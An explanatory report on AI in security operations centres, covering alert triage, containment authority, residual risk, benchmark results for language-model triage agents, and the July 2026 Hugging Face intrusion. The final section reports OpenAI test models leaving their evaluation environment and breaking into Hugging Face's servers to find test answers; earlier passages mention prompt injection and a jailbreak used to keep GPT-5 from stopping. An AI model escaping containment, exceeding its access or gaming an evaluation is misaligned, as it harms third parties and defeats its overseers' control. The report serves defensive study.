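# AI in security incident response: triage, access revocation, escalation and the acceptance of residual risk

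## What happens when a security alert arrives, and where does AI come in?

Security incident response means detecting attacks on an organisation's computers and accounts, stopping them and repairing the damage. The team that does this, the security operations centre (SOC), may be in-house or belong to a hired provider. It works mostly from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. A lot of harmless activity also matches these patterns, so a person or a system has to decide which alerts deserve attention. AI systems now make or prepare many of those decisions, and some can also act, for instance by disabling an account.

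Hubbard (2026) writes in *The Augmented Analyst* that every security operations center (SOC) follows the same five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to the real attacks.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose someone signs in to a finance employee's work email account at 02:00 from an unknown device. A few minutes later, they create a rule that forwards incoming mail to an address outside the company. The employee may be abroad with a new phone and want her mail in a private inbox, which breaks company policy but may do little harm. Or a thief may have her password and be collecting invoices to send a customer a convincing copy with different bank details.

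The mail system logs both events and sends a copy of the log to the company's security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects records from many sources for analysts to search. The events match a detection rule in the SIEM, a written condition such as "unknown device and new external forwarding within an hour", and this raises an alert. The company's endpoint tools, which monitor the programs running on its laptops and servers, raise no alert because the thief is using his own machine.

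That silence matters because SOCs rely heavily on endpoint tools. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Endpoint alerts were the most common trigger for a response (86%), ahead of automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). Crowley quotes Maxim Deweerdt, a SANS instructor, who thinks that most teams have deliberately built their endpoint coverage but only assumed that they cover accounts and identities.

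Triage is the first decision on the alert, whether to dismiss it or escalate it. Many SOCs rank their analysts in tiers, with tier 1 taking the first look, tier 2 investigating in depth and tier 3 handling the hardest cases. At 02:00 the tier-1 analyst may well work for an outside provider, since companies often buy in off-hours monitoring or first-line triage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guideline for this work, SP 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. It recommends ranking them by risk, with factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the activity has progressed and how recoverable the damage would be.

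An analyst may never look at the alert. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a median of roughly 100 a day from a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, so the typical SOC is probably much less overloaded than Fuchs's figure suggests.

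If the analyst mistakes the thief's sign-in for a business trip and closes the alert, she has made a false dismissal, which means closing an alert as harmless when a real attack caused it. People rarely look at a closed alert again until something else goes wrong, so accuracy is the first thing to ask about any AI system that does triage.

Suppose she escalates instead, passing the alert to someone with more expertise or authority. (Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" only for adding resources or changing time frames, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. In everyday usage, "escalation" covers both.) A tier-2 analyst calls the employee, who has been asleep at home all night, and the SOC declares an incident. An incident lead takes over the coordination and first calls the system owner, who is responsible for the finance department's mail and payment systems. The owner knows,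 though the logs don't show it, that the employee has to release the supplier payments at 07:00.

Containment is action that stops an attack from spreading. Here it means deleting the forwarding rule and revoking the account's access to the company's systems. Changing the password may not be enough, because the thief's session runs on a token, a digital credential that keeps a user signed in. Revoking access also locks out the employee along with the thief, four or five hours before the payments fall due. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions, but they also want incident handlers to be able to choose such actions by hand. They note that leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service.

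By morning the analysts have searched every other account's sign-in records for the thief's device, and recovery can begin. The employee gets a new password and new tokens, the system owner confirms that payments work again, and the incident lead writes an after-action report.

Company policy requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code on a phone. The report shows that the finance department has a security exception, a recorded permission to depart from a security rule, usually for a limited time, because its old accounting program cannot handle the second step. To make up for this, the company had set up the alert on unknown devices as a compensating control, meaning a substitute for a required safeguard that is missing. At 02:00, that alert was therefore the only protection against someone using a stolen password to get into the department's mail, and the tier-1 analyst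 could not tell this from the alert itself.

Until the company replaces the accounting program, a stolen password will still open the account. This is residual risk, the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards. Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Here that might be the finance director as the risk owner, the person who has the authority to manage the risk and is accountable for it, though the rules on who may sign vary. An analyst has no such authority, but wrongly dismissing an alert has much the same practical effect as accepting the risk, since the company carries on with a risk that nobody with authority has considered.

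### Incident response inside risk management

Older guidance treated responding to a break-in and granting a security exception as more separate matters. Revision 2 of SP 800-61, published in August 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues explain that this made sense when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, a separate team handled them, and the work was usually finished in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

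Revision 3, from April 2025, therefore replaces the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response. Govern, Identify and Protect run all the time and support the response. The old phases map onto the new functions as follows.

| Phase in Revision 2 | Functions in Revision 3 | In the finance case |
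|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Deciding who may disable accounts; granting the exception |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus the Improvement part of Identify | The SIEM alert, triage, the call to the employee |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, plus Improvement | Revoking access, deleting the forwarding rule, restoring the account |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement | Reconsidering the exception |

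In practice, the changes are mostly in timing and in who takes part. In the old cycle, the lesson about the exception would have waited for the post-incident phase. Nelson and colleagues say that teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them, so the risk owner might hear about the exception while the account is still disabled. They also include leadership, lawyers, human resources and the owners of the affected systems, as well as incident handlers. They say that an incident response policy usually states which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that a contract with an outside provider should state whether the provider may deactivate a service on its own. Someone must likewise have authorized an AI tool to disable accounts before it does so.

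Revision 3 no longer explains how to carry out each step because, according to Nelson and colleagues, the details change too often for a static publication. Organisations outside the US government use it voluntarily, and any organisation can keep a different lifecycle. Its glossary has no entry for residual risk or risk acceptance. The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, is more explicit, basing recovery on "verified system integrity and accepted residual risk".

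### Playbooks, statistical models and agents

Automation entered this work long before language models did. Products on sale today mix three mechanisms that behave quite differently on the finance alert.

A playbook is a fixed list of steps. People can follow it by hand, and SOCs also run playbooks as programs on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software. The playbook for a suspicious forwarding rule might look up the country of the sign-in, open a ticket, suspend the account if the country is on a list, and page the analyst on duty. An engineer can read the playbook beforehand and know what it will do, but it goes wrong in cases its writer did not think of.

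A statistical detection model replaces the written condition in a detection rule. It learns either from past events that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless (supervised machine learning), or from an account's ordinary behaviour, so that it can flag anything unusual. For the sign-in at 02:00, the model outputs a score, say 0.94 out of 1, but does not investigate further. The SOC picks the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but gives analysts more false alarms.

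A language-model agent chooses its own next query. Software gives the model the alert and a list of tools, such as a SIEM search and a device register. The model writes a query, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next query. This repeats until the model produces a verdict with reasons. On the finance alert, it might first search for other accounts that the unknown device has tried to sign in to. If the search returns the accounts of eleven colleagues, the next query can check whether any of those sign-ins succeeded. The playbook would not have run these searches, because its writer planned for only one account.

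This freedom has drawbacks. The agent may take different steps to investigate the same alert on different nights, and it can state a wrong conclusion confidently. It also reads text that outsiders wrote, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email to try to change what the agent does, a technique called prompt injection.

The three mechanisms often work in sequence. A statistical model raises the alert, an agent investigates it, and a playbook disables the account. "AI responded to the incident" can therefore mean that a language model chose the action, or only that it wrote a summary before a script ran. In the strict sense, an AI responder can take containment actions as well as recommend them. In an October 2025 research note reprinted by the vendor Sangfor, the consultancy Gartner lists response among the uses of "AI SOC agents" but says that only some of them carry out the response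 as well as advise on it.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system. It also recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Disabling the finance account at 02:00 changes the state of a system but is fairly easy to reverse, so the first recommendation calls for human approval while the second could allow the tool to act alone. A company has to set the tool's autonomy level for that kind of action beforehand.

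### How widely SOCs use them

About four in five security teams now use AI in some form, and very few let it run with little oversight. Survey figures for levels of use between these two depend heavily on the question asked.

Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 78% of respondents' organisations actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. The 536 respondents all came from organisations that already used AI or planned to, which probably pushes the figure up, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Among the organisations using AI, 21% were still experimenting, 33% had it in early production, where it was not yet essential, 27% called their deployment mature and 11% called it mission-critical. Only 7%, or about 5% of the whole sample, described it as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. These figures cover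 every use of AI in security, including but not limited to handling alerts.

Crowley found that nearly the same share of respondents, 79%, used AI, but only 36% had made it a defined part of how their SOC works. The other 43% used it outside any defined workflow, as an analyst does when she pastes the 02:00 sign-in record into a chatbot on her own initiative. Kohgadai found that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC today and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. It is a little surprising that a vendor's figure is half the SANS one, probably because the vendor's question, like Crowley's stricter one, concerns AI in the running of the SOC itself. The same spread appeared a year earlier, when ISC2 (2025), a professional body, found that 30% of 436 respondents' teams had integrated AI security tools.

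Figures for each mechanism are weaker. The best available figure for statistical models comes from a survey by the vendor Darktrace, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 67% of respondents reported supervised machine learning in their security tools and 77% reported generative AI. Playbooks are harder to count. Nelson and colleagues list SOAR among the ordinary tools for analysing logs, and most practitioners do not expect AI to replace it soon. In Bromiley's survey, 59% expected AI to complement SIEM, SOAR and endpoint tools and 22% expected it to replace them, compared with 71% and 13% in 2025.

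Agents that work across a SOC's tools are still rare. In June 2026, Gartner estimated that they had reached 1% to 5% of their market, while AI assistants inside single products had reached 20% to 50%. Dropzone AI, which sells such agents and has little reason to understate their adoption, reports these figures in *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Gartner also warned of "agent washing", or selling any AI feature as an agent, so buyers may overreport their use of agents.

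Even so, use of AI agents is growing fast. A vendor-contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which it rose 118% in a year. The article doesn't give the starting level, so the share using agents may still be small. About 10% of those SOCs said that AI of any kind had brought them excellent value, and 71% reported some value or none.

In Bromiley's survey, 47% of practitioners used AI to investigate incidents and 39% used it in automated incident response. ISC2 (2026) observes that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up alert triage and log analysis, which junior staff traditionally did. In the finance case, the tier-1 analyst on duty at 02:00 does this work.

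## How accurately does AI decide which alerts matter?

In published tests, the best AI systems miss between 2% and 6% of the alerts that attacks cause, while simpler set-ups built on a 2025 model miss 40% or more. Attacks are far more common in these tests than in a working SOC, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. When attacks are rare, even a system that seldom misjudges a harmless alert will escalate many more harmless alerts than real ones.

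A system that takes over the tier-1 analyst's work can wrongly dismiss attack alerts or escalate harmless ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, a tool that dismisses every alert is right 99.9% of the time but detects no attacks. The useful figures are the miss rate, which is the share of attack alerts that the system dismisses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates.

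### Five ways to investigate an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this decision. The researchers built a benchmark named ALERT-BENCH from public logs of staged attacks on a company network. Software replays the logs in time order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose detection rules raise alerts as they would in a SOC. The AI system receives only one alert. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, look up an address or user name, count events over a period, look for unusual spikes and identify computers. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and give its reasons, without ever seeing the correct answer.

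The main comparison used 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues gave them to five common designs for language-model agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same search tools:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, choosing each one in the light of the last result.
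- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before it revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, and CoVe missed 70.2% while processing more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

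Few of these alerts were impossible to judge. All five designs missed the same 26, but at least one design caught each of the other 199. A SOC could in principle run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them flagged it. That would have cut the miss rate to 11.6%, but it would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, about 14% of the harmless total.

### Why the agents missed attacks

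Tsegai and colleagues then went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns.

The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When no search returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. But a search may come back empty because the agent picked the wrong user name or too short a period, and none of the five designs checked for that. The habit looks sensible overall because 937 of the dismissals made without any records were correct and 211 were false. Empty searches also explain only part of the problem, since the other 391 false dismissals came after at least one search had returned records.

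Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe reversed correct verdicts on real attacks, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67, a much worse failure for a SOC. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting the same evidence.

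The agents also investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. Dismissals should get more investigation, since closed alerts rarely get a second look. The number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%. Counting only searches that returned something, ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and three of the other designs also averaged fewer before dismissals.

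### AIDA: a separate challenger and a higher bar for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these three faults. It splits the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. All four share a record that they can add to but not overwrite.

1. An agent called the Strategist decides what to look for. The program, called the Executor, runs each search and writes the result into the record, noting whether the search found nothing or failed to run.
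2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a written verdict that cites the evidence.
3. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if something important is missing.
4. A third agent, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the objection. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive reason to think the activity harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If neither condition holds, it can order another round, up to three in all.

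In one harmless alert, for example, a user's mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist took this for a script using a stolen account and proposed to escalate. The Adversary pointed out that the record contained no failed login and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

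On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack, so very little of the analysts' work was wasted. The published figures imply 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts, a rate of 1.2%.

The Strategist caught all 218 attack alerts on its own, so the debate between the agents did not improve detection. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the agents never used the option of asking for more evidence.

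Tsegai and colleagues also removed the agents one at a time and tested on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Text processed, relative to Strategist alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Strategist and Adversary, no Judge | 3 | 9 | 2.2 |
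| Strategist and Judge, no Adversary | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |

Only the Judge made a statistically clear difference to the overall score. The version without the Adversary missed two fewer attacks than the full system and cost less than half as much to run. A SOC that is more concerned about false dismissals than false alarms might reasonably prefer that version, though the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

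The most likely reason the Strategist did so much better than the five earlier designs is its instructions. The agent was told that wrongly dismissing an alert is the worse mistake, that finding no related events does not prove an alert harmless, and that the alert's text may be the only sign of an attack when the activity is scanning. The Executor's tidier records may also have helped. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so some of the guidance may work better on this attack than on others.

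AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert on GPT-4.1, while Direct-Prompt cost less than $0.02. A SOC with 100 alerts a day, roughly the median in Kohgadai's survey, would pay about $11 a day for AIDA, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it.

The choice of model mattered more than its size. On the 300-alert subset, Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run in-house, matched GPT-4.1, missing 4 of the 54 attack alerts and raising 1 false alarm. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B missed none but raised about 31 false alarms, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. The same design can therefore work well or miss most attacks depending on the model, so a buyer can infer little about a product's accuracy from knowing only that it has "a judge agent".

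### How far the result carries

The attack in the main comparison was mostly noisy scanning of a web server. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from guessing the names of hidden directories and 94 from probing WordPress, a common website program, for weaknesses. AIDA missed four of the other five: all three from scanning for network services and one of the two from a user gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are the closest the comparison comes to testing AIDA on an attacker who has moved past the website.

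The sample is also easier to classify than it looks. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server answered with an error, raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures. Nobody could have written that filter without first knowing which alerts were attacks, and on a busy public website harmless visitors cause such errors all day. But because such a simple filter can outperform AIDA on this sample, the test is weak evidence of how well AIDA handles attacks that resemble ordinary work.

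The mail account theft in the finance case is such an attack. The largest group of harmless alerts in the comparison was 433 successful mail logins, and no successful mail login in the sample came from the attack. A system could therefore score perfectly on this group by dismissing every alert in it. The thief in the finance case has the right password, so he too would leave no failed logins, and the comparison cannot show how often AIDA would catch him.

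Tsegai and colleagues partly addressed the worry about variety by running AIDA, with the same instructions, on a second scenario that included an uploaded backdoor, password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA missed one of these and raised two false alarms. The missed alert was part of another directory search. The Strategist looked for a path that appeared only once, found only the original alert, and both of its reviewers accepted its conclusion. Separate reviewers help little when they all rely on the same incomplete search.

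GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 40.4% figure is not a good estimate for current models. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) gave models 589 questions about eight staged attacks on a fictional company, which the models had to answer by querying up to 57 tables of logs. A typical question starts from one alert and requires the model to trace a connection to another. A right answer earns 1 point, and finding a step on the way earns part of a point. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, averaged 0.606. This is a test of searching logs and not of triage, but poor searching was a major cause of the failures in ALERT-BENCH, so newer models would probably miss fewer attacks even in the simple designs.

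### What other tests measure

Measured accuracy depends a lot on how much of the evidence the model is given. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave the model each alert with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so it had to analyse the recording but not find it. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attacks and cleared all 80 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 and cleared 73. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, cleared only 46. GPT-5's miss rate was 5%, compared with the 40% in ALERT-BENCH. The difference comes partly from the newer model and partly from the ready-made evidence, but these two tests are not enough to separate the causes.

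The same models did worse when the task required more than a yes-or-no answer. In 25 full investigations with 229 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average case, but it got every question right in only 8 cases. One failed step, such as not extracting a malicious file from the traffic, led to wrong answers to the questions that depended on it. Accuracy figures also don't show that GPT-5 sometimes stopped with a policy-violation error. To get it through all the cases, Jajodia and colleagues used a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to override a model's safety rules), which a SOC cannot sensibly rely on.

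Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how consistently a model judges the same evidence. They ran four small models 100 times each on two half-hour stretches of web server logs, one from an attack and one from a quiet period. The alert was imaginary and read only "Suspicious behaviour". Given just the alert and a summary of the logs, no model ever called the attack malicious. When the models could choose among prepared searches, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and harmless in at most 4%.

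The rest of the verdicts were "uncertain", an option that ALERT-BENCH does not offer. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but always called the quiet period uncertain, so it would not have saved an analyst any work. The 800 runs also repeat just two cases, so they measure consistency much better than accuracy.

Amazon Web Services tested its own investigation agent on a larger and more varied set of 794 cases, made by replaying 129 patterns from past incidents in test cloud accounts with variations (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026, *SIR-Bench*). The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the harmless cases. The rejection rate may be nearer 69%, because the breakdown by type of attack adds up to about 100 false alarms, compared with 85 under the overall figure. The agent did worst on harmless cases that looked like malicious files running on a server,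 rejecting fewer than half, because the logs it could search record actions in the cloud account but not what happens inside each machine.

Begimher and colleagues are unusual in giving a human baseline. They estimate that tier-2 analysts working under time pressure catch roughly 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. These ranges come from SOC operating data, not from the same 794 cases, so the comparison is loose. But if it is even roughly right, an agent that misses 3% of attacks already catches more of them than the analysts who would check its work.

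Fewer studies use real alerts. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents, each with its own role, on several thousand investigations from working SOCs. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but no miss rate. Their definition of the false-positive rate, based on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", seems to describe false dismissals more than false alarms, so the figure is hard to compare with the others. Real data also bring a problem that staged attacks avoid. If the analysts' original decisions are treated as correct, an attack they missed counts as harmless, and an AI system that detects it is marked wrong.

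Some scores that vendors or reviewers might cite for triage don't measure whether a model can decide what to look for, which is where the ALERT-BENCH agents went wrong. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) consists of questions about reports on malicious software and on attackers' methods. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the questions are multiple choice, and an answer counts as exact only if it includes all the correct options and no others. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy at grading an alert's risk from data already prepared for the model.

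Some of the evidence is thin. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built a small triage agent and report that it scored perfectly, while a set of fixed rules missed 25% of attacks. They conclude that such agents can reduce missed detections. The test had six invented alerts, so a 25% miss rate means the rules missed one attack out of four, and the whole improvement is a single alert. An agent with a true miss rate of 40% would still catch all four attacks about one time in eight.

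### Why most escalations are false when attacks are rare

Attack alerts made up 18% of the main ALERT-BENCH sample and 60% of the Amazon cases. The share is much smaller in a working SOC, although estimates vary widely. Wei and colleagues cite research that found false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports of 40% to 45%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what counts as false, since an alert can correctly report a policy breach that has nothing to do with an attack.

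The share of alerts that come from attacks matters because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most alerts are harmless. Suppose one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack and AIDA performs as it did in the test. Of 10,000 alerts, 10 come from attacks, and AIDA escalates 9 or 10 of them. It also escalates 1.17% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 117. An escalated alert then has about an 8% chance of coming from an attack, compared with 95% in the test.

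If *p* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *c* the share of those that the system catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of escalations that are real attacks is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With AIDA's figures, this gives 45% when one alert in 100 is an attack, 8% at one in 1,000 and less than 1% at one in 10,000. Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection systems around 2000, and it applies to any detector, including a human analyst.

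The table applies the same sum to the systems for which both rates are available, again for 10,000 alerts with 10 from attacks.

| System | Miss rate in test | False-alarm rate in test | Attack alerts caught (of 10) | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt on GPT-4.1 (Tsegai and colleagues) | 40.4% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 |
| AIDA on GPT-4.1 (Tsegai and colleagues) | 3.1% | 1.2% | 9.7 | 117 |
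| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 2.9% | 26.6% | 9.7 | 2,660 |
| Tier-2 analysts, rough estimate (Begimher and colleagues) | 10–15% | 20–30% | 8.5–9 | 2,000–3,000 |

The systems were tested on different alerts, so the table does not rank them. It does show that two agents with almost the same miss rate can differ more than twentyfold in the work they create. The 8% also looks better when workload is considered, because analysts have 127 alerts to read instead of 10,000. At 100 alerts a day, that is little more than one escalation a day. AIDA produces about 29 more false escalations than Direct-Prompt for each extra attack alert it catches. Most SOCs would surely accept that trade-off, provided that analysts still read each escalation carefully when eleven out of twelve are false.

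Small tests cannot measure a false-alarm rate precisely enough for this calculation. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts that Jajodia and colleagues gave it, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would get the same result about one time in twenty. At that rate, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce about 370 false escalations, rather than the zero implied by the test result.

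### Checking accuracy in a working SOC

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on another SOC agent, states that commercial use of language models in security operations has outpaced peer-reviewed validation. Individual successes cannot replace that validation, because a case such as the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face can show what a system detected once, but not how often it misses attacks.

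A SOC can measure its own system's accuracy by rechecking closed alerts, but this is slow. At AIDA's test rates and one attack alert in 1,000, only about one closed alert in 32,000 would be a false dismissal. An analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts every day would take most of a year, on average, to find one. The percentage of dismissals that are correct also barely distinguishes a good system from a bad one. It would be more than 99.99% at AIDA's test rates, and about 99.96% for a system that missed 40% of attacks.

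Planting staged attacks among the ordinary alerts is much faster. With 100 planted attack alerts, a SOC can distinguish a 3% miss rate from a 40% one in a single exercise. The result holds only for attacks like the planted ones, so the exercise should include both quiet attacks, such as a login with a stolen password, and noisy ones, such as web scans.

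## What did AI do for the defenders in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and work out what the intruder had done, but the alert did not reach people quickly. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested on their hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face had no say in accepting that risk.

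Hugging Face described the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and in more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. These were the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
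| 11 July (Saturday) | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July (Sunday) | Agents have administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July (Monday) | Hugging Face cuts network access; the last recorded agent action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 starts OpenAI's investigation |
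| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### A correct alert with too low a priority

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, the records its systems produce about their own activity. The company says that correlating the signals from this triage flagged the intrusion. Correlating means linking signs that look minor on their own, like the unknown device and the new forwarding rule in the finance case. The company doesn't say in its disclosure which signals it linked, or whether an ordinary correlation rule would have found the intrusion without a language model.

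According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a security vendor's summary of the 27 July timeline, the software combined signals from running programs and from the SIEM into a coherent picture of an attack. But it did not raise the alert's criticality, the rating that decides how urgently people are notified, or page the on-call team. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* likewise describes a correlation engine that detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention.

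A third summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agrees about the criticality but describes the correlation as missing. Hugging Face's disclosure fits the first two accounts better because it credits correlation with the detection. The disclosure's list of fixes also includes paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week, which suggests that paging was slow that weekend.

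The case's main lesson on escalation is that a triage system has to assess how urgent an alert is as well as whether it comes from an attack. ALERT-BENCH scores only the verdict, so it would have counted this alert as a success, even though a correct alert protects a company no better than a false dismissal until somebody reads it.

The agents moved so fast that a SOC first reading such an alert on Monday morning would be too late to keep the intrusion small. By noze's daily counts, they took 7,677 actions on the Saturday and 3,892 on the Sunday, together about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 in the whole record. OpenAI found that they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

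Neither the disclosure nor the three summaries gives the time the alert appeared or the time a person first saw it, so the length of the delay is unclear. It was at most about 58 hours, the time from the agents' first access at 04:38 on Saturday to their last recorded action on Monday.

Paging people more readily would also wake them for some harmless alerts. The disclosure doesn't include the number of harmless alerts that would get the same rating, and one intrusion isn't enough to estimate it.

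Hatagale's conclusion that detection did not fail is a little generous. Kaspersky points out that the defences blocked many attempted attacks over several days, but nobody followed them up. The agents also used a single key to register 181 devices without triggering an alert. The agents' thousands of failed attempts probably made them easier to notice than a careful human intruder, so the case is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a quiet attack.

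### Reconstructing more than 17,000 events

AI was more clearly useful in the investigation. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which, according to Hatagale, came from an outside machine that the attacking agents had used as a base and where they had left their own records. The defenders' language-model agents went through the full log to build a timeline, extract traces to search for elsewhere, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

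Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the days such work would usually take. The team's estimate is plausible, though nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. A person who spent one minute on each event would need about 280 hours, although an experienced analyst would group or skip many of them.

The analysis also found stolen credentials that a simpler search had missed. The agents had encoded much of their data, and noze reports that a plain scan of the logs recovered only about 25% of the secrets that decoding did. This matters for containment because a team can't single out a credential for replacement unless it knows the intruder has it. But the decoding worked partly because the agents had left the key in their own logs, which a more careful intruder might not have done.

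The test that the agents were trying to pass involves attack code, and they had scattered pieces of it across Hugging Face's servers. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, reports that the team still struggled to tell this code from rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence. When in doubt, the team rebuilt the system from clean images, and it ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

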